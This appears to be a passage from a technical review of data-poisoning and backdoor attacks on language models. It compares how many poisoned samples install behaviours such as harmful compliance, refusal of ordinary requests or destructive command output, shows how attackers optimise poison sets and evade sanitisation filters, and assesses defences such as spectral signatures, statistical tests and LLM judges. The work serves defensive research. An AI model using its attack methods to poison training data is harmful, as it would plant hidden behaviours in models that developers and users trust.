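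More subtle behaviours appear to need more poison too. Bowen and colleagues tested an insecure-code backdoor, which trains a model to write code that works but contains a flaw. The clean examples have nearly the same prompts with a different year, so the model has to distinguish prompts by a small detail. Most of the GPT models they tested didn't learn the backdoor, even from 100 poison samples and five passes, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a backdoor with a fixed trigger reached 100% success within 896 training samples. A more complex conditional behaviour took about 60,000 samples to reach about 70%, including examples of when not to show the behaviour.

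Political bias was much easier to teach. In experiments by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score with at most 100 poison samples and no trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe a similar study in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers shifted a model's answers on topics the training examples didn't cover. These small counts are consistent with the argument that untriggered poison has to compete with clean text on its subject. Bowen and colleagues' clean training data consisted of passages from books, so the poison probably supplied nearly all the fine-tuning examples about Biden. A training set with several hundred balanced answers about him would be a harder test for the poison.

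Souly and colleagues found that training on German questions with English answers weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, as it had in Pythia. About 100 of these question-answer pairs reduced attack success to below 30% in models that had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poison samples.

### Which counts can be compared

The table gives the count at which each attack worked, or the range the researchers tested. The rates are shares of examples, not tokens.

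| Study | Model | Intended behaviour | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | comply with harmful requests | about 30–34 (fitted) | 3% to 0.03% | 80% |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | switch to German | 50–90 | 5–9% to 0.05–0.09% | over 80% |
| Wan and colleagues, false labels | Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | call hostile text positive | 100 | about 2% | 92.8% |
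| Wan and colleagues, correct labels | Tk-Instruct, probably 3 billion | call hostile text positive | 100 | about 2% | 55.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion | comply with harmful requests | about 50 | 5% to 0.5% | up to about 80% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | comply with harmful requests | 50–400 | 2% or more | near 0% |
| Wen and colleagues | open model, 4–7 billion | give one fixed topic label | 90 | below 5% | 91.4% (about 25% when clean) |
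| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4o | speak negatively about Biden | 25–100 | 0.5–2% | near-maximum bias score |

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant comes from comparisons within single rows. In each of the first two rows, the training set grew a hundredfold while the model, behaviour and training method stayed the same. The fifth row allows a similar comparison over a tenfold range. The two rows from Wan and colleagues isolate the effect of correct labels if both used the 3-billion-parameter model.

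The Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues and those of Tan and colleagues are the closest match between studies. Both teams used one pass through the data, the same learning rate and as many refusals as poison samples, and Tan and colleagues' threshold of about 50 also held for the 8-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues had used. The difference between 30 and 50 may arise because a model learns more from a full harmful answer than from a single word. But the teams also used different triggers and test questions, and the figure of 30 comes from a fitted curve.

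The remaining rows can't be ranked against each other. The counts for a topic label (90) and a hostile review (100) aren't directly comparable, because the first attack starts from a baseline of 25% and the second relies on ten passes. Bowen and colleagues report the strength of a bias, which can't be converted into a share of successful attacks. Poison sets of the same size can also vary in effectiveness, so even two rows with the same model and behaviour could differ because the researchers chose different samples.

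## The attacker's optimisation problem

When an attacker can plant only a few poison samples, the best choice depends on how they will affect the model the developer trains. Researchers therefore describe the attack as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem the developer fits a model to the poisoned data, and in the outer one the attacker looks for the poison that pushes the fitted model furthest towards the attacker's goal.

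### The two problems

Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison set and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training:

$$\hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta; z).$$

The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits the training example $z$, and $\hat\theta(P)$ stands for the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poison together. The outer problem is

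$$\max_{P}\; A\big(\hat\theta(P)\big)$$

subject to three limits:

$$|P| \le k, \qquad s(z) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } z \in P, \qquad C\big(\hat\theta(\varnothing)\big) - C\big(\hat\theta(P)\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $A$ measures the attacker's goal, which for a backdoor is the attack success rate. The first limit caps the poison count at $k$. In the second, $s(z)$ is the suspicion score that a filter gives example $z$, and the filter removes any example that scores above $\tau$. The third allows the poisoned model's clean accuracy, $C$, to be at most $\delta$ below that of $\hat\theta(\varnothing)$, the model trained without poison, because a larger drop might alert the developer. An attacker who simply wants the model to make more mistakes would drop this limit.

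Inverting this problem gives the success threshold, which is the smallest $k$ for which the best possible poison set reaches the attacker's chosen success rate.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The poison affects $A$ only through the trained model, so the direct way to evaluate a poison set is to train a model on it. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied a small case in which the attacker picks 4 poison samples from 900 candidates. There are about 27 billion possible sets, and at three minutes of fine-tuning per set, trying them all on one graphics processor would take about 155,000 years. With 9 samples, there are about $10^{21}$ sets. In pretraining, evaluating each set would require a complete pretraining run.

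An attacker could instead start from one poison set and improve it step by step. This requires knowing how the trained parameters change when a training example changes. The exact formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The search can also get stuck at a poison set that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

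Neural networks add another difficulty because training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss and ends at different parameters when the random seed changes. The attacker can therefore only maximise an average of $A$ over training runs that haven't happened yet.

### From a single point to a filtered dataset

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) were the first to set up such a problem for support vector machines, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The inner problem is easy for these models. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and its solution usually shifts smoothly when one training point moves. The researchers used this smoothness to calculate which way to move a poison point so that the classifier's loss on a separate set of examples rose fastest.

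They trained classifiers to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from 100 images. Adding one poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they chose as examples. Each search in these first experiments began with a random image under the wrong label, which did much less damage than the optimised image at the end. The small training set probably contributed to the size of the effect, because 100 images of 784 pixels each only loosely determine the boundary between the classes. Results varied widely when they repeated the experiment with other images.

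Biggio and colleagues did not include a filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, made the filter one of the attacker's constraints, the limit $s(z) \le \tau$ above. This makes the full problem even harder, because the filter learns what normal data look like from a dataset that already contains the poison. They simplified the problem by fitting the filter to the clean data alone and assuming that it removed no clean examples. At the low poisoning rates they studied, the simplification weakened the attack only slightly, since refitting the filter as the poison changed raised the final error by only a few percentage points.

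The attack targeted linear classifiers for spam and for film reviews. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then used one of five filters to remove the most unusual 5% of each class, and the same poison had to get past whichever filter the defender picked. Test error still rose from 3% to 24% on the spam data and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

The attacks worked because they accounted for the defender's filters. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters failed. When the defender of the spam data filtered by training loss, a version of the attack that ignored only that filter caused 10% error, compared with about 24% for the version that accounted for it. The attacks did less damage on two image datasets, and Koh and colleagues leave open what makes a dataset vulnerable.

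### Approximations to the inner problem

One way to avoid retraining is to fix a target model in advance. The attacker picks parameters $\theta^*$ that behave badly on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well, and then looks for poison that would lead training there. At the minimum of the total loss, the slopes contributed by all the examples cancel out:

$$\sum_{z \in D} \nabla \ell(\theta^*; z) + \sum_{z \in P} \nabla \ell(\theta^*; z) = 0.$$

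Once the attacker has fixed $\theta^*$, the first sum is constant, and the search for poison requires no training. (The condition also implies a minimum poisoning rate for each target, since the poison has to offset the pull of the clean data.) On the spam data, Koh and colleagues used this method to raise the model's error to 17% in 27 seconds. Using gradients to solve the original nested problem took almost five hours, even with a graphics processor, and raised the error less.

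The shortcut depends on the loss having a single minimum. In a neural network the slopes can cancel at many points, and training may end at another one. When Muhamed and colleagues tried a related method on an 8-billion-parameter language model, its success rates for three backdoors were 2% to 6%, while randomly drawn poison sets averaged 20% to 34%.

Influence estimates keep the original goal but replace retraining with a calculation. If $g_z$ is the slope of the loss on a candidate example and $g_A$ the slope of the loss that the attacker wants to lower, then adding the candidate lowers the attacker's loss by an amount roughly proportional to

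$$g_A^{\top} H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. For large models, researchers replace $H$ with something much cheaper to compute. The attacker can then score every candidate once and take the $k$ highest.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, the individual scores may be inaccurate, because they describe a tiny change to one version of the model, while fine-tuning makes many large changes. Muhamed and colleagues compared the ranking from TRAK, a popular method, with the measured effect of each candidate on its own. The correlations for the three backdoors were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17, so in the last case higher-ranked candidates tended to have slightly less effect.

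Adding up scores also ignores how poison samples interact. For one backdoor, four copies of the best single candidate gave 0% attack success, and the four best candidates gave 49%. Four candidates chosen one at a time, with each addition tested by fine-tuning, gave 76%. Relying more heavily on the estimates can also hurt the attacker. In a test on a small model, expanding the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000 raised the estimated influence of the chosen sets but lowered attack success from 36% to 16%. A larger pool probably contains more candidates whose influence the method overestimates, and it selects those.

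### Choosing the poison set

Muhamed and colleagues replaced the influence estimate with a learned approximation of the whole inner problem. They fine-tuned the victim model on each of several hundred to a few thousand poison sets and recorded how well each set worked. They then trained a small language model to predict the result from a set's text. This let them score hundreds of thousands of new sets with little compute and fine-tune the victim only on a shortlist.

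The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three backdoors. Within each row of the following table, only the choice of poison samples differed, while the trigger, behaviour, clean data and poison count stayed the same. The clean data contained about 900 or 1,000 examples.

| Backdoor | Poison count | Average random set | Best of 120 random sets | Best set by TRAK | Set chosen with the predictor |
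|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse ordinary requests | 9 | 20% | 58% | 48% | 80% |
| Output a destructive command | 9 | 29% | 49% | 43% | 69% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 48% | 56% | 58% |

The 120 random trials used about as much computing time as the predictor and its shortlist. Much of the gain over an average set therefore comes from trying many sets and keeping the best, which requires no special method. For the third backdoor, the predictor added only 2 points to TRAK's result. The researchers also used a lenient success criterion for that backdoor, counting any reply that contained a stock phrase of agreement, whether or not harmful help followed.

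The study's headline figure is an attack success rate that ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the poison set. The 80% came from the refusal backdoor. The paper doesn't identify the set behind the 3%, but in the same setting the sets with the highest total TRAK scores reached only 3% to 6%. The range may therefore compare a misguided choice with a very good one, in which case the gain over the random average of 20% is a better measure of the benefit of selection. TRAK reached 76% on this backdoor when the researchers penalised similar samples and tuned the penalty.

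Selection also helped in quite different settings. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial service that gives customers no access to the model's internals. With 2 poison samples and 200 clean ones, random sets had an average success rate of 16%, the best of 200 random sets reached 46%, and the selected set reached 72%. In a test with a shopping agent, 750 random pairs of poison samples had a median success rate of 0% and a maximum of 84%, while the best selected pair reached 91%.

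The search is affordable for fine-tuning attacks. A scaled-down version of the Llama experiment, with 1,500 fine-tuning runs, took about 76 hours on one processor and cost $75 to $150 by the researchers' estimate. They did not try pretraining, where a single run costs far more.

They also solved a simpler problem than the full one. They limited the number of poisoned examples and found that the backdoor fired without its trigger less than 5% of the time, but they didn't limit how suspicious the examples could look or test any filter. Limiting suspiciousness would rule out some sets of poisoned examples, so the success rates could fall.

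### Why random sets overstate the threshold

The success threshold depends on the best poison set of each size, but most experiments test typical sets. If a typical set fails, a better set of the same size may still work, so a threshold measured with random sets is an upper bound on the true threshold.

In the scaled-down refusal experiment, with 4 poison samples and 200 clean ones, 82% of random poison sets never succeeded, and the average success rate was 4%. A researcher who tried three random sets would have had a 55% chance of seeing all three fail completely, and would then reasonably have concluded that four samples weren't enough. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, but the selected set of four reached 72%, so an attacker who wants 50% success needs at most four poison samples in this setting.

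Muhamed and colleagues compared sets of equal size, so they didn't measure how many random samples it would take to match a selected set. In the toy model, going from 20% to 80% success takes 16 times as much poison, so it would take 144 random samples to match nine selected ones.

The real number could be much smaller, because success can rise more steeply than that. When the researchers built a set for the refusal backdoor one sample at a time, success rose from 0% with two samples to 33% with three and 76% with four. If random sets improve as quickly once they start to work, a few extra samples would close the gap. The researchers also used the smallest counts at which they had seen meaningful success, where the choice of samples probably matters most.

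The implications are less clear for attacks with hundreds of poison samples, such as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Strong and weak samples average out in a large random set, so one random set should perform much like another. This averaging doesn't limit how much better a deliberately chosen set could perform. The 250 documents were enough without selection, so an attacker who selected documents might need fewer.

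### What the attacker doesn't know

The nested formulation assumes that the attacker can work out $\hat\theta(P)$, which depends on the clean data, the model, the filter and the training method. Biggio and colleagues call it generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, and suggest using a substitute dataset from a similar source. Koh and colleagues justify giving the attacker full knowledge by arguing that a defender should be safe even from an attacker who has it. Anyone estimating a real attacker's threshold needs to know how much each gap in the attacker's knowledge reduces the attack's success.

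**Test data.** An attacker who wants to raise the error rate may not know which examples the model will face. When Koh and colleagues optimised their three attacks on the spam classifier against the training data instead of the test data, the error rates were 10.9%, 16.5% and 19.0%, compared with 18.3%, 22.6% and 23.7% when the attacks used the test data. The clean error rate was about 3%, so the attacks added between a quarter and a half less error without the test data.

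The same attacks mostly still worked when the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after one pass through the data. The exception was against the filter that removes examples with high training loss, which now prevented much of the damage because poison designed to fit one model well may fit a slightly different model badly. The strength of the defender's penalty on large weights mattered for some attacks. With a penalty one-tenth as strong as the attacker had assumed, and a filter based on distance from the class average, the model's error fell below 10% under one attack but still reached 22% under another. Against this filter, stronger penalties generally helped the attacker, since they left the model less able to fit both the clean data and the poison.

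**Model.** Muhamed and colleagues tested ten poison sets selected for Llama-3-8B and ten random sets on nine other models. For each model, they compared the best set from each group by how readily the model produced the target behaviour. The selected set did better on six of the nine models for two of the backdoors and on four for the third. Chance alone would give six or more about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the advantage carries over to other models. The comparison also overstates what an attacker without access to the target model could achieve, because they couldn't tell which of the ten sets worked best on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, the selected set did better for all three backdoors, and by a wide margin for the refusal backdoor.

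The Kimi experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to know a model's architecture if they can pay to fine-tune the same model the victim uses. But the trial runs in that experiment also used the victim's clean data, which a customer would not normally have.

**Amount of clean data.** The attacker may also misjudge how much clean data the poison will be mixed with. Most of the Llama experiments used the whole training set for each update, which makes the result reproducible. When Muhamed and colleagues trained this way with twice the clean data in the scaled-down setting, attack success fell from 72–92% to zero for all three backdoors. When they trained on the same doubled data in batches of 32 examples, which is closer to ordinary practice, attack success still reached up to 71% in some runs.

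A likely reason is that the two methods dilute the poison differently. Four poison samples among 200 clean ones supply about 2% of each update computed on the whole dataset, and doubling the clean data cuts this to 1%. In a batch of 32, one poison sample supplies about 3% of the update however large the dataset is, and the model still trains on it once per pass. This fits the hypothesis of Souly and colleagues that the poison's effect depends on how many updates include it.

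When batches are small, an attack's outcome depends on the random order of the training examples, which an outsider can't know or control. Across five seeds, the selected sets still had a higher average success rate than the best influence-based sets, but individual runs differed widely. Souly and colleagues found that random shuffling was the most effective arrangement in fine-tuning, so the attacker might lose little by not controlling where the poison lands. But an attacker who gets only one attempt may need extra poison to make success likely under most of the orders the developer's seed could produce.

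## Finding poison in the corpus before training

A defender who removes the poison before training has no backdoor to find or repair afterwards. But almost every document in a pretraining corpus is clean, so even a filter that rarely errs will flag far more clean documents than poison samples. A hypothetical corpus of 260 million documents with 250 poison samples would have about one poison sample per million documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, it would be as large as the biggest corpus in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues.

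### Rare poison and false alarms

A filter in effect runs a separate hypothesis test on each document, and the null hypothesis is that the document is clean. For $k$ poison samples among $n$ documents, a filter with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ produces a set of flagged documents in which the share of poison is

$$\frac{Rk}{Rk + F(n-k)}.$$

With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the filter flags 225 poison samples and about 260,000 clean documents, so only about one flagged document in 1,160 is poison.

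This is still a good filter for a developer who deletes everything it flags. The developer loses 0.1% of the corpus and leaves 25 poison samples in it, well below the 100 that failed to install the gibberish backdoor. The filter is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether an attack has happened. The number of false positives would vary by about 510 from one such corpus to the next by chance alone, so 225 extra flags wouldn't be noticeable. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take more than 4,000 hours.

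Inspecting documents at random is far worse. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen documents include no poison is about $e^{-mk/n}$. To bring this down to 5%, a defender needs

$$m = \frac{n \ln 20}{k} \approx \frac{3n}{k},$$

or 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a single poison sample. At a minute each, that is about 52,000 hours of reading.

Combining the two methods works much better. Poison is 900 times more common among the flagged documents than in the whole corpus (0.9 divided by 0.001), so a random sample of about 3,500 flagged documents gives the same 95% chance. One person could read that sample in about 58 hours. One confirmed poison sample may also help reviewers find others that share a phrase or a source with it. This assumes that reviewers recognise poison, which is easier for gibberish than for a false medical claim in an otherwise ordinary article.

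False positives are a much smaller problem in fine-tuning. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones will flag about 45 poisoned examples and 10 clean ones. Inspecting 600 examples at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned.

### Detecting poison without identifying it

Most filters give each document a suspicion score and flag those above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but lets more poison through. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study how far a few unusual values must stand out before any test can detect their presence. Their work is about statistics in general, not data poisoning, but the problem they study closely resembles this one.

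In their model, clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Poison scores have the same spread but a higher mean, $\mu$. A filter with 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to a cutoff of 3.1 and $\mu = 4.4$. The table shows the effect of raising the cutoff in the illustrative corpus while keeping the same scores.

| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Clean documents above it | Poison samples above it |
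|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 260,000 | 225 |
| 4 | 8,200 | 161 |
| 5 | 75 | 66 |
| 6.2 | 0.07 | 8 |

At the highest cutoff, the filter would flag about eight poison samples and probably nothing else. If real scores looked like this, the defender could confirm an attack in minutes.

The value 6.2 comes from the size of the corpus. The chance that a clean score exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the highest of $n$ clean scores should lie near the point where $n e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which is

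$$t = \sqrt{2 \ln n} \approx 6.2.$$

(A more exact calculation gives 5.8.) A single poison sample has to stand out by about this much to rise above all the clean documents. If there are $k$ poison samples, chance will push the highest of them about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ above their mean, and a test that looks only at the highest scores needs

$$\mu > \sqrt{2\ln n} - \sqrt{2 \ln k}.$$

For 250 poison samples, the requirement is $6.2 - 3.3 = 2.9$. If the attacker keeps the count fixed while the corpus grows, only the first term increases, and for a large enough corpus the requirement is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. This term grows very slowly, rising only from 6.2 to 6.9 when the corpus becomes 100 times larger.

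In the illustrative corpus, a typical poison sample stands out on its own at a shift of 6.2, and the theoretical limit for detecting that the corpus contains any poison is a shift of 2.9. This limit is optimistic because the theory describes what happens as $n$ goes to infinity. With a shift of 2.9, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 250 poison samples exceeds 6.2. With a shift of 4, we would expect three or four to exceed it.

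A defender can sometimes detect poison even though no single document is conspicuous. The test that Donoho and Jin propose, higher criticism, counts the scores above each possible cutoff and compares that number with what clean data would produce:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_t \frac{N(t) - n\,p(t)}{\sqrt{n\,p(t)\,(1-p(t))}}.$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of scores above $t$, and $p(t)$ is the chance that a clean score exceeds $t$. In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2.04. About 22 unshifted scores and 21 shifted ones should exceed a cutoff of 4.08. Clean data alone would give about 22, varying by only about 5, so a total of 43 is strong evidence that some scores are shifted. But a score above the cutoff is about as likely to be unshifted as shifted, and 98% of the shifted scores fall below it.

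The most informative cutoff in this example is twice the shift. Scores that high are rare in both groups, but much rarer in the unshifted group.

Higher criticism has an advantage over looking at the highest scores when $k$ lies between about $n^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt n$, which is 127 to 16,000 in the illustrative corpus. The smallest detectable shift in that range is

$$\mu = \sqrt{2 \ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{k}\right)}.$$

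In a large enough corpus, no test can reliably detect a smaller shift, even if the defender knows both $k$ and $\mu$. For 250 poison samples the formula again gives 2.9, so the collective test helps very little. It would help more against several thousand weakly suspicious documents.

The theory assumes that the scores are independent and that the defender knows the exact distribution of clean scores, including its far tail. Neither assumption holds for web text. Copied pages have almost identical scores, and some unusual clean documents have extreme ones. If only one clean document in 10 million were a corrupted file or a list of codes with an extreme score, 26 clean documents would exceed the cutoff of 6.2, outnumbering the eight poison samples. Donoho and Jin extend their results to several other distributions, but the defender would still have to know which one applies.

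The theory also assumes that the score has already been chosen. A defender who doesn't know what to look for could try 1,000 different scores and raise the cutoff from 6.2 to about 7.3 to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. The higher cutoff is a small drawback if one of the scores picks out the poison.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, derive the score from the data. They start from the idea that a model trained on poisoned data learns a strong internal signal for the trigger, because the trigger predicts the attacker's label well. Poison that looks ordinary in the raw data may therefore stand out in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each input.

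Their method has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and compute their representations, $R(x_i)$.
3. Subtract the average representation, $\bar R$, from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
5. Give each example the outlier score $\big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$ and remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest poison count that the defender considers possible.
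6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other labels, and train a new classifier on what remains.

The method works if $v$ points from the clean examples towards the poison. Suppose poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

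The last term adds variance of about $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the ordinary variance, which is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, then $v$ lies close to that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates nearly all the poison from the clean data if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The condition requires the two averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of a class is poison, and about 2,500 apart for 250 poison samples in 260 million documents. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method could work with a smaller gap. But the poison still has to add variance comparable to the corpus's natural variation, which at one in a million would take a gap of roughly 1,000 standard deviations. The gap has to be this large because the defender doesn't know which direction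 separates the poison from the clean data. With a score that already picked out that direction, a gap of 6.2 standard deviations would be enough. Pretraining text also has no class labels, so a defender would first have to find another way to group it.

The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In eight attacks with 250 poison images each, it left 57 of them in the hardest case and at most 24 in the others. Even with 57 left, attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. But the method also removes clean images. With the limit set at 250, it removes 375 images from every class, including a total of at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset.

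*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a subtler attack that defeated the method. It uses poison images whose representations differ little from those of clean images in the target class. The test data contained 100 poison images among 800, and the method selected 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poison, although a random selection of that size would have included about 17 poison images.

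More recent tests on models for computer code show how much the settings of the spectral signature defence matter. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe pieces of code and planted backdoors that made them give one fixed, false description. They compared three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In five of the nine cases, the settings researchers usually choose left attack success higher than another setting did. The difference was largest for a trigger that varied from sample to sample, at a 5% rate, where the usual settings left attack success at 100% and the best ones cut it to 4.3%. The best settings depended on the attack, so a defender couldn't easily choose them in advance. Using ten or more directions of variation worked better at a 1% rate, while using one to three worked slightly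 better at higher rates.

Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of the poison that the filter removed, was a poor guide to whether the defence had worked. Across all the experiments, its rank correlation with the reduction in attack success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Recall doesn't reflect how much poison there was at the start. Removing 90% leaves 25 poison samples if there were 250, but 250 if there were 2,500. In a test with Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, the filtered data was 99.96% clean, which means the filter had removed about 96% of the poison, but one backdoor still worked every time. However, all the success rates in that test are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been very few test inputs.

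*GradSentry* (2026) uses a related method to filter fine-tuning data for language models. It computes the gradient of each example (the change in the parameters that the example alone would produce) and removes examples whose gradients are spread over unusually many directions. The method doesn't have to compare examples with one another, but computing a separate gradient for each would take a lot of computation for a whole pretraining corpus. The paper tests it only on fine-tuning.

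### What filters catch in practice

Filters that have been tested fall well short of catching 90% of poison with a 0.1% false-positive rate. One common approach flags text with high perplexity, on the assumption that poison is harder for a language model to predict than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which studies backdoors in data meant to improve benchmark scores, tested this approach with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison for one task and none for two others. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more. The poison had lower perplexity than the clean examples, so flagging low-perplexity text would have worked much better, but the defender would have had to know that in advance.

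Developers filter corpora for low quality, not for poison. In Graf and colleagues' simulation of planted comments, these filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims survived.

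Quality filters do no better with code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to spoil training data, including a service that feeds plausible but faulty text and code to web crawlers. Defects such as invented facts or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of the code samples, yet a public set of filters for code passed 93.6% of the service's output, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters judge how a document looks rather than whether it is correct, so a small formatting change raised the share of another tool's text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

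A language model can judge the content instead. *RAGuard* (2026) reports results for BERT, a language model older and much smaller than today's assistants, trained to recognise poisoned documents. The documents were for a system that looks up text when it answers a question, not for training. On one dataset, about 85% of the documents BERT flagged were poison (its precision), but it found only 23% of the poison. The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. In the illustrative corpus, the same classifier would flag 57 poison samples and 10 million clean documents, so its precision would fall to about 0.0005%.

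The table compares the filters by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. When poison is rare, this ratio is roughly how many times more common poison is among flagged documents than in the whole corpus. A filter that flags documents at random has a ratio of 1.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative filter | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Perplexity (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 0–2.8% | at most 5% | below 1 |
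| Web-text curation (Graf and colleagues) | 94.5% | 92.8% | 1.02 |
| Code curation (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| BERT, first dataset (*RAGuard*) | about 23% | about 4% | 5–6 |
| BERT, second dataset (*RAGuard*) | 47–49% | 24–27% | about 1.9 |

The newest filters use a large language model as a judge, which reads each sample and decides whether to keep it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests one version in which the judge first reads 1,000 samples and lists suspicious themes, then removes every sample that matches one. The paper reports that judges stopped standard attacks, but that some poison still worked after every data filter tested, even when the judge had a full description of the attack.

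No known study has measured a judge's false-positive rate at the scale of a pretraining corpus, and small tests can't establish it. A judge that flags none of 1,000 clean documents could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, by the same calculation that gives $3n/k$ for random inspection. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 780,000 documents in the illustrative corpus. To show that the rate is below one in 260,000, a researcher would need to test the judge on about 780,000 documents known to be clean and find no false positives.

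The variety of web text makes it harder to filter out poison without also removing clean examples. On data with no poison, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and captions, removed 5–10% of the examples from single-source collections and 20% from an equal mixture of two sources. A filter that looks for unusual groups of examples may be flagging differences between sources as poison.

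Judges also take a lot of computation. Reading a token takes a model about a third as much computation as training on it, so a judge as large as the model under development would add about a third to the computation for pretraining. A judge a tenth of that size would add about 3%. The developer could also run a classifier that uses less computation first and give the judge only the text the classifier flags, but the judge would then never see any poison the classifier missed.

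### How data selection can concentrate poison

Developers often score their data for quality and train only on the best of it. This can remove poison, but it can also raise poison's share of what remains. For example, suppose a large corpus contains 250 poison samples, and a quality filter keeps 40% of them but only 10% of the clean documents. Only 100 poison samples would remain, but their share of the data would be about four times higher.

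Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, derive a general formula. Suppose a pool of examples has poisoning rate $r$, and a selection program (the selector) keeps a fraction $b$ of the pool. Let $S_p$ be the share of poison samples that it keeps and $S_c$ the share of clean ones. The two kinds together must make up everything it keeps:

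$$b = r S_p + (1-r) S_c.$$

Of the selected examples, the share that is poison is $rS_p/b$. Dividing this by the original rate gives the enrichment

$$E = \frac{S_p}{b} = \frac{S_p}{rS_p + (1-r)S_c}.$$

Enrichment exceeds 1 whenever the selector keeps a larger share of the poison than of the clean data. It can't exceed $1/b$, because the selector can't keep more than all the poison.

In one experiment, a supplier's false statements made up 0.5% of the pool and the selector kept the top 5%. The enrichment was 12.8, so selection raised the poisoning rate to 6.4%. By the formula, the selector kept $S_p = 12.8 \times 0.05 = 64\%$ of the poison. In a pool of 100,000 examples, selection would reduce the number of poison samples from 500 to 320 but raise the poisoning rate, because only 5,000 examples would remain.

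Selection has therefore made the attacker's task slightly harder if a backdoor needs a fixed number of poison samples, but it has made the attack much stronger if the effect depends on the poison's share of the data. The length of training also matters. A developer who makes 20 passes over the selected 5,000 examples, instead of one pass over all 100,000, shows the model poison about 6,400 times instead of 500. The total amount of training is the same in both cases, so the number of exposures rises by the same factor as the poison's share.

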